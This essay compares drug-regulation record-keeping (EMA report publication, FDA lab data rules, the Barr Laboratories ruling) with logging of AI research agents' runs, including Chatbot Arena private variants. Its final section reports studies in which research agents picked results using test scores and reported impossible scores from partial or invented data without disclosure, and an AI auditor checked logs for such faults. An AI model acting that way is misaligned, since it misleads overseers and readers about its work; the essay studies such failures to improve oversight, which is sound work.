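EMA suspended publication in 2018, when Brexit was forcing it to leave London. Pink Sheet's *EMA Looks For Efficiencies For Companies* reported that the agency planned to restart in September 2023. Since April 2025 the policy has also covered extensions of existing products, major changes in how doctors may use a drug, and applications that failed or that the company withdrew, according to Kirkegaard (2025). Including failed and withdrawn applications is especially useful against selective reporting, since a company has little reason to advertise a failed application. EMA had planned to publish individual patient data in a second phase, but Mondaq, a legal news site, reported at the relaunch that this was unlikely soon.

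In 2025 EMA published 5,370 documents, totalling 2,439,274 pages, from 92 applications. It also answers requests for unpublished documents. That year it gave full or partial access in 309 cases and refused 14 outright. Another 421 requests were waiting for staff to begin work on them. For many researchers, delay is now probably a bigger obstacle than refusal.

Some companies still go to court. Teva is challenging EMA's decision to release documents about its scientific advice on the drug Ferinject without all the redactions Teva wanted. The court refused to suspend that decision in March 2025 and heard the case in February 2026. Biohaven sued in December 2025 to have EMA's entire report on a drug application the company had withdrawn treated as confidential while patent proceedings continue. Mylan brought a case over a safety report and dropped it in January 2026.

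### The benefit and the reading time

Tamiflu and Study 329 are famous because they went badly wrong, so they may exaggerate how much a typical full report reveals. Beate Wieseler and colleagues at Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care made a broader comparison covering 101 trials, described in Medical Xpress' *Clinical trial outcomes are more complete in unpublished reports* (2013). The full reports gave complete information on 86% of the outcomes that matter to patients, compared with 39% for journal articles and registry entries combined. Many of the details missing from the public sources concerned harms.

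Reading full clinical study reports takes far longer than checking a registry. The applications that EMA published in 2025 averaged about 26,500 pages. A reviewer who read a page a minute for eight hours a day would need 55 working days to finish one. The COMPare team needed less than a working day per trial. Its check would have caught the added measures in Study 329, but not the misfiled suicidal events or the unverified pneumonia diagnoses in the Tamiflu trials.

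Le Noury's team made the work manageable by using the study report to decide which patients' forms to open. Reviewers of an AI agent's research could likewise use a run ledger to choose which trace logs to read. This works only if the developer has kept all the logs and lets the reviewers choose among them.

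## Drug-quality laboratories: the rule that every test result is kept

US drug manufacturing rules are the closest legal precedent for keeping an AI agent's abandoned runs. They cover whether each batch of a drug contains what its label states, whereas clinical study reports cover whether the drug works. Before a company sells a batch, its laboratory tests samples against specifications, which are limits set in advance. For example, the active ingredient may have to measure between 90% and 110% of the labelled amount.

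Title 21, section 211.194 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), which collects the rules of US agencies, requires laboratory records to include "complete data derived from all tests" needed to show that a drug meets its specifications. Under section 211.192, the company must also investigate any unexplained discrepancy or failed specification and record its conclusions, even if it has already shipped the batch. The record-keeping rule dates from 1978, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2012).

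These rules hinder "testing into compliance", which BioPharm International describes as testing a batch repeatedly until one sample falls within the limits, then accepting the batch on that single result. Suppose a batch is slightly too weak, but measurement error lets it pass any one test 30% of the time. An analyst who can test it up to five times and report the first pass has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of releasing it. The reported result is genuine, as it is when an AI agent reports the best of many seeds.

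### What Barr Laboratories did with failing results

Barr Laboratories made generic drugs in New Jersey and New York. FDA inspectors criticised its testing in 1989, 1991 and 1992, and the government then sued. Judge Alfred Wolin of the US District Court for the District of New Jersey decided the case, *United States of America v. Barr Laboratories Inc*, in February 1993, and his opinion still shapes how drug laboratories treat bad results.

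For years Barr had rejected a failing result whenever a retest passed, usually without any documented investigation. By the time of the hearings, it had a more careful procedure for chemical tests. The laboratory first looked for a mistake, and if it found none, two other analysts retested the same sample. Barr released the batch if both retests passed and the average of all three results also passed.

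For the weak batch above, this procedure would raise the chance of release from 30% to at most 36% (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3²), much less than testing until something passes would. The court still rejected it, because a fixed formula left out the product's history and other tests on the batch. Under Barr's procedure, results of 89, 91 and 91 would pass a limit of 90. An FDA inspector testified that if the three values lay within the instrument's precision, it would be a "real gamble" to assume the true value was 91.

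The government also lost an important point. It wanted every result outside the limits to count as a batch failure, which Wolin considered extreme. He distinguished laboratory mistakes from operator errors and process faults in the factory. A result caused by a laboratory mistake isn't evidence about the drug. If the fault arose in the factory, the bad result is real, and more testing can't improve the batch.

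### When a company may set a result aside

The court required a laboratory to start investigating before it retests. The number of retests is a matter of scientific judgment, but the laboratory must set a limit in its procedure beforehand and reject the batch if results are still unsatisfactory when it reaches that limit. Relying on the inspector's testimony, the court wrote that three passes out of four or five out of six can't overcome an unexplained failure, but seven out of eight possibly can. If errors are independent, the weak batch in the example would pass seven retests in a row about once in 4,600 attempts, and a good batch that passes 95% of single tests would pass all seven about 70% of the time.

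Averaging can hide failures. If the minimum is 90, results of 89, 89 and 92 pass on average, although two of the three are too low. The court accepted averages for microbiological tests, which naturally vary a lot, but wanted the failing values included unless a statistical test showed them to be anomalies. It was much stricter about tests of whether tablets differ from one another, because averaging hides those differences.

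Wolin also limited what Barr could leave out of studies that use past batches to show that a manufacturing process is reliable. Barr could exclude a result only if an investigation had traced it to an analyst's or operator's error. If a passing retest had merely cast doubt on a result, the result had to stay in. Barr also had to include every batch by default and explain any gap in the chronological series. A run ledger that gives a reason for each excluded run would serve the same purpose in an AI project.

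The government asked for the recall of 15 batches, and the court ordered 12 recalled. Four of the court's decisions depended heavily on the reason for setting a result aside.

| Batch | What went wrong | What Barr did | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspirin with codeine | One tablet in ten had 64.8% of the labelled codeine | Tested 50 more tablets, which all passed | Recall |
| Hydrocodone with acetaminophen | Potency was outside the limits | Retested twice and passed both times | Recall |
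| Propylthiouracil | Results were outside the limits | Documented suspected analyst errors and retested with the correct standards | No recall |
| Hydroxyzine | Potency and uniformity were outside the limits | Investigated both problems thoroughly and weighed all the data | No recall |

Fifty good tablets were not enough to pass the aspirin batch, because Barr had no reason to think the first ten were unrepresentative. Barr also had to stop distributing 24 of its 58 products until it showed that their manufacturing processes worked (Pink Sheet, *Barr Labs Ordered to Cease Distribution of 24 of 58 Products*).

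The court let Barr destroy the minutes of its management quality reviews because the record-keeping rules did not mention them. An AI agent's trace log mixes test results with the agent's discussion of them, so a rule copied from drug laboratories would cover only part of the log.

Wolin's ruling was mainly about investigating failures and deciding which batches to release. Paul Vogel, an FDA official, was more explicit about keeping discarded data. He told an industry forum after the decision that a company must keep even a result it has shown to be invalid, along with the justification for invalidating it, according to Pink Sheet's *Quality Control Lab Data Must Be Retained by Pharmaceutical Firms*.

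### How the rule works on computers

FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018) explains what complete data means in a computerised laboratory. The guidance is not binding, but it interprets binding regulations on current good manufacturing practice (CGMP), the minimum standard for making drugs. A company may exclude a result from its decision about a batch if it has a documented, scientifically sound reason. The original result still stays in the batch record, with the investigation report that justifies excluding it. That record goes to the company's quality unit, which approves or rejects batches.

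Laboratories also need audit trails, which are secure, computer-generated, time-stamped records that a reviewer can use to reconstruct how someone created, changed or deleted a file. FDA recommends that system administrators, who can alter files and settings, not be responsible for the files' content.

Many purity and potency tests use chromatography, in which an instrument separates a sample into its components and measures them. Each injection of a sample is roughly equivalent to a run. The software should save the data after every injection, including aborted ones, and the company should investigate and justify each abort. If an analyst reprocesses the same data with different settings, the laboratory must keep every result, so the rule covers discarded analyses as well as discarded experiments.

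A company also has to be careful about when it declares a test invalid. According to FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), an analyst who spills a sample should document the spill immediately and should not finish the test just to see how it comes out. Otherwise the analyst could mention the spill only if the result was bad. An AI agent that notices a corrupted data file halfway through a run could likewise wait for the result before deciding whether to report the problem.

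### Trial injections and the recycle bin

Some laboratories have tested into compliance by running real samples as unofficial "trial" injections, supposedly to check that the instrument was ready. The 2018 guidance prohibits this. Laboratories should normally check the instrument with a standard solution, and any real sample they use must be well characterised and come from a different batch.

FDA's *Ava Inc. MARCS-CMS 721180* (2026), a warning letter to a drug manufacturer in Illinois, describes one case in which an analyst's trial injection of a sample gave a result above the limit. After a second trial injection, the analyst repeated the test from another position in the instrument. The company reported the passing result and neither reported nor investigated the failures from the trial injections. Ava's written procedure called for a trial injection that was not to be processed as raw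 data. Ava replied that the injections were meant to verify the condition of the system, but FDA found that the company had generally reported trial results when they passed and disregarded them when they were worse.

Inspectors found the trial results by looking beyond the official batch records. They found charts from the instrument position that analysts used for trials, and an activity log that listed samples run from such a position over two years. They also found deleted test sequences in a computer's recycle bin. Another instrument's usage log showed drug testing during a week in September 2025, but its audit trail showed no activity. This gap shows that the record was incomplete, but it doesn't prove that anyone deleted data, because an analyst said the instrument often crashed.

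At Auriga Research, a contract laboratory in Bengaluru, the inspectors' main complaint about failed tests was that the laboratory explained them poorly. FDA's *Auriga Research Pvt. Ltd. MARCS-CMS 730694* (2026) describes a sample that failed its first test, a follow-up test and two repeats. The laboratory then changed instruments and reported a pass. For another sample, it invalidated the first test, a follow-up and five repeats, blaming a weighing error and a poorly prepared electrode without scientific justification. The number of tests alone would have raised suspicion, but inspectors needed the investigation files to judge whether the explanations were justified.

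These letters do not show how often inspectors miss something. Inspectors can easily check a recycle bin, but a more careful cheat would leave less evidence. Long audit trails can also be hard to interpret. At the Czech company Interpharm Praha, more than 5,000 of about 9,000 audit-trail entries recorded deletions, manual adjustments of measurements or similar actions, according to *Comprehensive Data Manipulation*. Some laboratories have nothing to inspect. *FDA Warning Letter* describes an instrument whose data disappeared whenever someone shut down the laptop.

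Inspectors read the records at the laboratory and may copy them, but the company doesn't have to publish them. FDA tells its inspectors to watch the laboratory at work and examine its raw data. The agency posts its warning letters online with confidential details blacked out, so a reader of the Ava letter can learn that a result exceeded the limit but not what the result was. An AI company could likewise let reviewers examine its discarded runs without revealing its training methods to competitors.

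### Where AI research differs

A batch of tablets has a true potency, and the laboratory measures it by a known procedure against a fixed limit. When two tests of the same sample disagree, the disagreement needs explaining. The agent in the earlier example tried 200 configurations to make a model less deceptive, each a different method. If one cut deceptive answers by 3%, it is hard to say whether it failed, because nobody had decided what would count as success.

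The Barr ruling would not fully solve this problem. It allowed companies to leave batches made by a different process out of a reliability study if they explained the omission. A developer could likewise say that the 199 unreported configurations were made by a different process.

Drug companies also try many formulations before settling on one. That search does not by itself make the final tests misleading, because every batch of the chosen product must meet its specification. For an AI agent, the equivalent is a held-out test of the chosen method with a pass mark set in advance. The drug rule fits this final test well. The developer would log every attempt and could discard a disappointing score only by documenting a fault in the test. The developer could not rerun the test with new seeds until one run passed, because that would be testing into compliance.

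For exploratory work, it makes sense to keep every run but require explanations for only some. Software can save every run without anyone defining failure. The developer would have to explain only the runs it left out of a reported comparison, and one sentence could cover a group of crashes. The Barr court wanted a written report on each failure within thirty business days, which would be excessive for an agent that crashes fifty times overnight.

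The drug rules make some allowance for exploration. The 2022 guidance does not address tests that a factory does solely to decide whether to adjust its equipment during production. But Ava's trial injections show how a company can misuse this category. An agent should have to label a run as exploratory before starting it, and the system should log every run, whether or not it has that label.

Errors are also harder to define in machine learning. A crash or a corrupted file is similar to a spilled sample, but a low score from an unlucky seed shows how the method really performs. Bugs are the most difficult case, because an agent that checks its code only after bad scores will tend to remove the bugs that hurt its results and leave in those that help. Drug laboratories have a similar weakness, since failing results trigger most investigations. An AI developer can reduce the bias by rerunning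 every affected configuration after a fix, including the ones that scored well.

FDA inspectors have a legal right to enter a drug factory and examine its records. Outside reviewers of AI research generally have no such right, though records of computing use might help them notice missing runs. Strict inspection can also discourage testing. Joel Davis, a former FDA compliance official, warned that companies might run fewer optional tests for fear that inspectors would misread the results, according to Pink Sheet's *QC Lab Data Must Be Kept and Investigations Documented*. An AI developer with the same fear might skip useful checks or run early experiments on machines that keep no log.

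## Machine learning: experiment trackers, public training logs and the hidden variants on Chatbot Arena

Many machine-learning teams already keep something close to a run ledger, because experiment trackers record most of it automatically. These programs save the settings and results of each run so that researchers can compare runs later. Two widely used trackers are MLflow, which is open source, and Weights & Biases, a commercial service. Researchers adopted them for convenience rather than for audits, and both let users delete disappointing runs, which a drug laboratory may not do with test results.

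### What a tracker records

According to a blogger who writes under the name Claudia, MLflow gives each run an ID and stores its settings, measurements and tags in a database, and files such as trained models in a separate store. Weights & Biases keeps similar material and by default also captures the program's printed output and the load on the hardware. These tools record the scientific content, such as the accuracy and the learning rate, only if the researcher's script logs it or turns on a feature that logs common values automatically.

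Here are five invented lines from the ledger of the company that wants to make its model less deceptive. All five runs use the same model and data. Before training, the model answered 73% of the validation questions honestly. (Validation questions are the ones a team uses to choose between runs.)

| Run | Code version | Learning rate, seed | Honest answers | Fate | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
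| 001 | a41f | 0.00003, seed 1 | 70% | Discarded | Worse than before training |
| 002 | a41f | 0.00090, seed 2 | none | Crashed | Out of memory at step 410 |
| 003 | a41f | 0.00012, seed 3 | 82% | Reported | Best score |
| 004 | a41f | 0.00035, seed 4 | 74% | Discarded | Refused many harmless questions |
| 005 | a41f | 0.00008, seed 5 | 78% | Discarded | Lower score than run 003 |

A tracker can fill in the first four columns if the script is set up properly, and it can usually record that run 002 crashed. It would list the other four as finished. A person or an agent has to add which run went into the paper and why the others did not. The reason for leaving out run 004 is particularly useful, since the refusals don't show in its score. Runs made outside the tracker, such as a quick test on a laptop or a script with tracking turned off, don't appear.

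### Who can delete a run

Weights & Biases' *Delete runs* explains that users can delete runs by selecting them in the web app or by writing a short script that deletes every run meeting some condition. The sample script deletes all finished runs, but users can substitute their own condition, such as a low score. Weights & Biases says users can restore a run only within seven days of deleting it. If that fails, they can upload logs by hand, so a tracker can also contain entries added afterwards.

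The one small trace of a deleted run is that nobody can reuse its ID. This helps if the reviewer already has a list of IDs or the project numbers its runs in order. A company that hosts the software itself also sets how long the system keeps a deleted run's data before it can remove it permanently.

Claudia explains that deleting a run in MLflow only changes its status in the database from active to deleted. Databricks, a data platform that hosts MLflow, keeps deleted runs for 30 days and lets users display them with a filter, according to Microsoft's *View training results with MLflow runs*. The same page describes a command that deletes every run created before a chosen time.

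Weights & Biases says administrators can limit who may view, edit or add runs in a project on its tracker. But the administrators normally work for the same company as the researchers, so a tracker is good evidence about the runs it contains but weak evidence that there were no others. A company could easily strengthen that evidence by sending an outside party a copy of each run's entry as the run starts.

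### The expected best score for a given number of tries

Even a complete record of experiments needs a summary that readers can use. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) proposed reporting the best score a researcher would get, on average, from trying n configurations. Readers can then compare two methods at the same number of configurations.

The calculation uses the scores the team already has. If someone draws n configurations at random, the best of them scores v or less only when all n do, and the chance of that is P(V ≤ v)ⁿ. Subtracting the chance that all n score below v leaves the chance that the best score is exactly v. The expected best score is then

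E[best of n] = Σ v × [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ],

where the sum runs over the observed scores and P is the share of observed runs at or below (or strictly below) each score.

Take the four completed runs in the ledger and suppose that the company drew their learning rates at random. For n = 2:

| Score v | Share of runs at or below v | That share squared | Chance that v is the best of two |
|---|---|---|---|
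| 70 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| 74 | 2/4 | 4/16 | 3/16 |
| 78 | 3/4 | 9/16 | 5/16 |
| 82 | 4/4 | 16/16 | 7/16 |

The expected best of two tries is (70 × 1 + 74 × 3 + 78 × 5 + 82 × 7) / 16 = 78.5%. The expected best is 76% for one try, 79.8% for three and 80.5% for four. The reported run cut deceptive answers from 27% to 18%, a reduction of a third, while a single run would on average cut them to 24%, a reduction of a ninth. Both figures are accurate, but a company planning to train its own model once should expect the smaller reduction.

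Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this estimate is too low on average because the formula can draw the same run twice. Averaging over the six distinct pairs in the example gives 79.3% instead of 78.5%. In one of their simulations with 25 runs, the error made the worse of two text classifiers look better. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) replies in part that statisticians often prefer a slightly biased estimate, and also compares the methods on variance and total error. A reader who has the individual scores can use either version, which is a good reason to publish the scores along with the curve.

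The number of configurations tried can change which model appears better. Dodge and colleagues tuned two text classifiers with 50 random configurations each. Logistic regression, the simpler method, had the higher expected score with fewer than 10 tries, and a neural network had the higher expected score with more. Dodge and colleagues also used expected scores to estimate how much searching earlier papers had left unreported. Matching the published score of BiDAF, a question-answering model, took about 55 tries and 18 days of computing on a graphics processor. This is a rough estimate of the original team's search, because Dodge and colleagues had to guess which settings that team had considered.

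A more serious limitation for AI research agents is that the formula assumes each configuration is an independent random draw. If an agent adapts its runs to earlier scores, the curve no longer predicts what another team would get from n tries. Dodge and colleagues also point out that researchers often can't measure how much past experience helped them choose a sensible range of settings. An agent that starts with notes from an earlier project has the same hidden advantage.

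### What conferences ask for in 2026

Dodge and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen papers from EMNLP 2018, a large conference on language processing. Of these, 74% gave at least some of the best-performing settings, but only 10% gave the number of configurations tried and 8% gave the range searched. Conferences have since adopted checklists that cover some of these details.

NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, rejects papers without review if they omit its checklist. The checklist in the 2026 template includes questions about how authors chose their hyperparameters and what their error bars measure. Under the guidelines, authors should also disclose whether the whole project needed more computing than the reported experiments, for example because of "preliminary or failed experiments that didn't make it into the paper". An author can satisfy this by writing that the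 project used about three times as much computing as the reported experiments. That would alert a reviewer to unreported runs but not reveal how many there were or how they scored. Answering "No" to a checklist question is also generally not grounds for rejection.

The NeurIPS (2026) handbook also lets authors upload up to 100 megabytes of code and data, which would easily hold a run ledger. NeurIPS requires authors to describe any agents they used to implement a method if the agents were an important or unusual part of it. It also has a category for papers about negative results but warns that the standard will be high, so most failed runs will never become papers.

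Conferences on language processing share a reviewing system, ACL Rolling Review, whose checklist draws partly on Dodge and colleagues' list. The version that authors filled in for a 2024 conference includes questions about the total computing budget and whether the paper makes clear if a result is a maximum, a mean or a single run. The second question addresses the practice of reporting only the best of many runs. Since EMNLP 2025, the completed checklist has appeared as an appendix to each accepted paper, as announced in ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025). Readers can therefore hold authors to their answers, but they still have no list of runs to check them against.

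### Teams that published their training logs

A few teams have published much more than a checklist. In 2022 Meta released the logbook of OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters. The engineers on duty had recorded crashes, restarts and changes of settings during training. Meta's paper on the model reports at least 35 manual restarts over two months because of hardware failures. Training also became unstable several times, and the engineers recovered by lowering the learning rate and restarting from an earlier saved copy. At one point they tried a simpler optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the model's weights), saw progress stall and switched back.

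Outsiders learned from the log that the final settings were partly the result of repairs. A team that copied only the planned settings would probably have run into the same instabilities without knowing which remedies Meta had tried and dropped. The log also helped with planning, since it showed how often hardware fails at that scale.

Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, has released the training data, code, intermediate checkpoints and Weights & Biases logs of its OLMo models. Its researchers traced sudden jumps in the training error of earlier OLMo models to long repeated sequences in the data and to the way they set the models' starting weights. They changed both for OLMo 2. Because the data and checkpoints are public, other researchers can test that explanation.

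Public training logs mostly cover a few very expensive training runs. Teams rarely train a model of that size 200 times and pick the best, so the logs are more useful for engineering than for detecting selective reporting. Selection is more likely in the smaller experiments used to choose a model's design, and in the choice of which finished version to release.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

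Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where users type a question, get answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to score each model with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for ranking players from pairwise contests. The chance that model A beats model B is 1 / (1 + 10^((S_B − S_A)/400)), where S_A and S_B are their scores. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes, and a lead of 11 points means winning about 52%.

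Companies could test unreleased models on Chatbot Arena under false names, see the scores, and publish only the version they preferred. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025, and the models' answers about their own identity. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta, all tested in the month before it released Llama 4, and 10 to Google. Meta's total was 43 when they included the site's separate leaderboard for images. They found no private models from academic laboratories.

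Several of these researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, so they had an interest in the outcome. They knew how many variants had been tested but could not see most of the scores, so they had to estimate the inflation in other ways.

Two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, submitted separately to Chatbot Arena, scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied, correctly, that the uncertainty ranges overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. But a company that can choose which score to publish can exploit that noise by publishing the higher one. Two different variants of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

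Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation, but their paper gives two conflicting results for it. The gain is about 100 points for 10 variants in a summary box, but about 50 points for 20 variants in the main text. If variants' scores follow a bell curve, the first result implies a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27, so two random variants would differ by an average of 73 or 30 points, respectively. The 38-point gap between Cohere's two larger variants fits the second result better, though one pair is weak evidence. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily, which is a fair criticism of both results.

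Arena itself estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and estimates that the gain shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. A rough calculation for equally good variants gives a figure of similar size. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error of a score is about 6 points, so the highest-scoring of 50 such variants would gain about 14 points by chance.

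Much of the dispute is therefore about what counts as inflation. Arena counts only the part of a score that comes from luck, which fresh votes remove. Singh and colleagues also count the advantage of picking the variant that voters truly prefer. Arena regards that advantage as a benefit of testing because, in its view, a good benchmark should help companies find their best model.

### An accurate score that still misleads

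Suppose company A tests 27 variants whose true scores average 1200 with a standard deviation of 25. The best will have a true score of around 1250, so it will score about the same in fresh votes. Company B has a better training method, whose variants average 1230, but it submits only one and trails A by about 20 points. Both published scores are accurate, and a user who wants the model that Arena voters like best should choose A's. But an investor or researcher would be wrong to conclude that A knows more about training models, and anyone would be wrong to expect A's next model to do as well without another 27 tries.

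Choosing among variants can also favour one that suits Arena's voters without being better at other work. In April 2025 a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation reached second place, but Meta released a different version. New votes on the tuned version would have confirmed its score, but users would have learned little from them about the model they could download.

Testing private variants also gives a company more user data. When Singh and colleagues went from one variant to three, the share of Arena prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a separate experiment, they trained a model on mixtures with increasing amounts of Arena data, and its win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that this benchmark has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the gain may not carry over to human voters. To settle this, reviewers would need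 to know what each company trained on as well as its scores.

### How Arena's rules have changed

Arena denied having a secret policy. It said that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any provider could use private testing, and that it had evaluated nine pre-release models for Cohere. It also promised some changes. Readers can compare Arena's policy of 30 April 2026 with what Singh and colleagues had asked for.

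| Recommendation | Policy in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every variant's score permanently | Arena gives the scores of unreleased models only to their provider |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Providers may test several variants, as far as Arena's capacity allows |
| List every model removed from testing | Arena keeps a public list |
| Test models that need more votes more often | Arena usually samples public models equally, with more for new and leading ones |

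If a company tests a model privately and then releases it, Arena now marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, which deals well with scores that were high by luck. If a model appears on Arena before its public release, the company must also confirm in writing that it will release the identical model, which addresses the Maverick problem. Once Arena starts testing a public model, it will not stop the test and will publish the score. A company can still withdraw an unreleased model at any time, and the policy does not require anyone to disclose how many variants came before the published one.

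Singh and colleagues accept that companies have good reasons to test privately, and a company might stop if every weak prototype became public under its name. Arena could avoid this by publishing only the number of variants and the spread of their scores, and only after the model's release. It already has these figures, and they would reveal very little about how the company trained its models.

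## Tests of whether logs expose selective reporting by AI research agents

Outsiders had to piece together how many model variants each company had tried on Chatbot Arena. A reviewer could see every attempt in an AI research agent's logs, but that only helps if someone can detect selective reporting in them. In two 2025 experiments, Luo and colleagues measured whether research agents choose results by their test scores, and whether an auditor catches more faults with the logs than without them.

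The tests covered two open-source systems that turn a short task description into a finished paper. Agent Laboratory goes through fixed stages, from a literature review to a written report. The AI Scientist v2 explores a tree of experiments and develops the branches that look most promising.

### How two systems chose which result to report

A researcher who trains several models should use validation data to choose among them and use the test data only once, at the end. Both systems have a built-in scoring step that compares finished experiments and picks one to develop or report. Luo and colleagues found that this step had access to the test results, so they measured how much those results influenced which experiment it picked.

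They invented the task so that it could not have been in the language models' training data. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, which a hidden rule labels "accept" or "reject". A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place. The systems had 20,000 labelled rows for training a classifier, 5,000 for validation and 10,000 for the test.

Luo and colleagues took five candidates from each of 20 projects, choosing ones that ranked in the same order on the training, validation and test data. They ran the scoring step on the five and recorded which one it selected. Then they reversed the order of the test scores and changed nothing else. For example, test scores of 90, 85, 80, 75 and 70% (invented figures) would become 70, 75, 80, 85 and 90%. They ran each version ten times per project, which gave 200 selections with the original scores and 200 with the reversed ones.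 A scoring step that did not use the test data would have selected candidates the same way in both cases.

| Rank in training and validation | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed scores | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, reversed scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
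| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

After the reversal, Agent Laboratory still chose the best-trained candidate more often than any other, but much less often than before. The AI Scientist v2 chose the worst-trained candidate in nearly half of the trials, up from none with the original scores. A researcher should look for a bug when a model does badly in training and very well on the test, but this system tended to select such a model instead.

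The experiment doesn't show how much this habit inflates the results of real projects. When nobody has tampered with the scores, a candidate that does well in validation usually does well on the test too, so choosing by either score often leads to the same candidate. The inflation might then be no more than the few percentage points in the earlier example with 20 equally good methods. The 200 choices also come from only 20 projects, so they are less independent than choices from 200 separate projects would be, though that can hardly explain a jump from 0% to 49%.

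Reviewers could suspect this fault without seeing any discarded runs, because they can check in the systems' public code what the scoring step receives. To learn whether the fault changed a particular paper, they would need the validation and test scores of the discarded candidates.

Luo and colleagues also found faults unrelated to discarded runs. In one test they secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, which caps a valid method's accuracy at about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported scores above the cap in 5 of 20 runs, including three scores of 100%. It had used only part of the data or made up new data, and its papers did not always mention this.

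Both systems also chose datasets poorly when Luo and colleagues asked them to pick 4 of 20. The AI Scientist v2 picked from the easiest of five difficulty levels 47% of the time when its instructions listed the best previous score on each dataset, compared with 18% when they did not. Agent Laboratory picked the first four datasets on the list in 82% of runs. Both systems made these choices before running any experiment, so a list of runs would not reveal the problem.

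### What an auditor noticed with and without the logs

For the audit experiment, Luo and colleagues assembled 200 projects for each of four faults, and half of each set had the fault. The auditor, Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, always received the task description, the paper and rules for detecting the fault. In one of the two conditions, it also received the trace logs and the code. It had to answer yes or no and explain its answer.

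| Fault | Detected, paper alone | Detected, with logs and code | False alarms, paper alone | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of benchmark | 67% | 87% | 52% | 42% |
| Test data leaked into training | 47% | 83% | 56% | 22% |
| Misuse of metrics | 42% | 76% | 44% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 32% | 67% | 25% | 27% |
| All four | 47% | 78% | 44% | 30% |

The auditor was right 51.4% of the time with the paper alone, about as good as a coin toss, and 74.0% of the time with the logs and code. For post-hoc selection, the extra material doubled the detection rate but did not reduce false alarms. Even with the logs and code, the auditor missed a third of these cases, more than for any other fault. One likely reason is that an auditor has to compare many runs to find selection, whereas a single line of code can put test data into the training set.

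Luo and colleagues report p-values below 10⁻⁷ for all four improvements. For post-hoc selection, the published accuracies (53.5% and 70.0% of 200 projects) give a p-value of roughly 0.001 on the same kind of test. This is much weaker evidence than the reported p-value suggests, but still good evidence that the logs and code helped.

### How many of the auditor's flags would be right

Half of the projects in the experiment had the fault, but a journal might see it in a much smaller share of papers. Suppose 1 paper in 10 has it. The chance that a flagged paper really has the fault is then

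(0.10 × 0.67) / (0.10 × 0.67 + 0.90 × 0.27) = 0.067 / 0.310 ≈ 22%.

The same calculation for 1,000 papers, 100 of which have the fault, shows where the errors come from.

| Out of 1,000 papers | Paper alone | With logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty papers flagged | 32 | 67 |
| Sound papers flagged | 225 | 243 |
| Share of flags that are right | 12% | 22% |
| Faulty papers missed | 68 | 33 |

A journal that rejected every flagged paper would turn away 243 sound papers and 67 faulty ones. The auditor would be more useful for choosing which papers a person should check. Someone who checked the 310 flagged papers could catch up to 67 of the 100 faulty ones, compared with about 31 if they picked 310 papers at random. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 27% to about 7%.

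The 1 in 10 figure is an assumption, and the true share could be much higher if many papers come from systems that choose results by test score. If half of all papers had the fault, 71% of the flags would be right.

The detection rates are also uncertain. Luo and colleagues tested two systems and one auditor model, all from 2025, and stronger models have appeared since. Leaked test data and misused metrics were too rare in the systems' own output, so the researchers planted these faults by editing the code and logs. Planted faults may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. The auditor model was also told which fault to look for, and a journal's reviewer would not be.

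The results table has no condition with only the logs or only the code, so readers can't tell how much each contributed. This is the biggest gap for deciding what to demand from developers. Luo and colleagues also did not test a plain run ledger. With a ledger, a simple script could rank the reported run among all the runs without relying on a language model's judgment.

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) compares an AI reviewer of agent-written papers, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, with a review that also examines the files behind the papers. It concludes that the AI reviewer can't be trusted on its own and that the fuller review revealed three kinds of failure.

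A Russian news report, *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), describes a larger trial in which almost 1,000 agents produced 936 studies in 12 weeks. The agents attached code and data to their studies, and agents that reviewed papers for a journal reran the experiments and found errors that were not apparent from the manuscripts. However, rerunning the attached experiments does not reveal runs that the author left out.

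### Two agent-written papers with nothing hidden

Reviewers can also use records to clear an agent of suspicion. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. One question was about the personas that language models take on, and the other was how to detect when a table of data no longer resembles the data a model is used to. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model calls and additional money for computing. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' two papers, and both were clear rejections.

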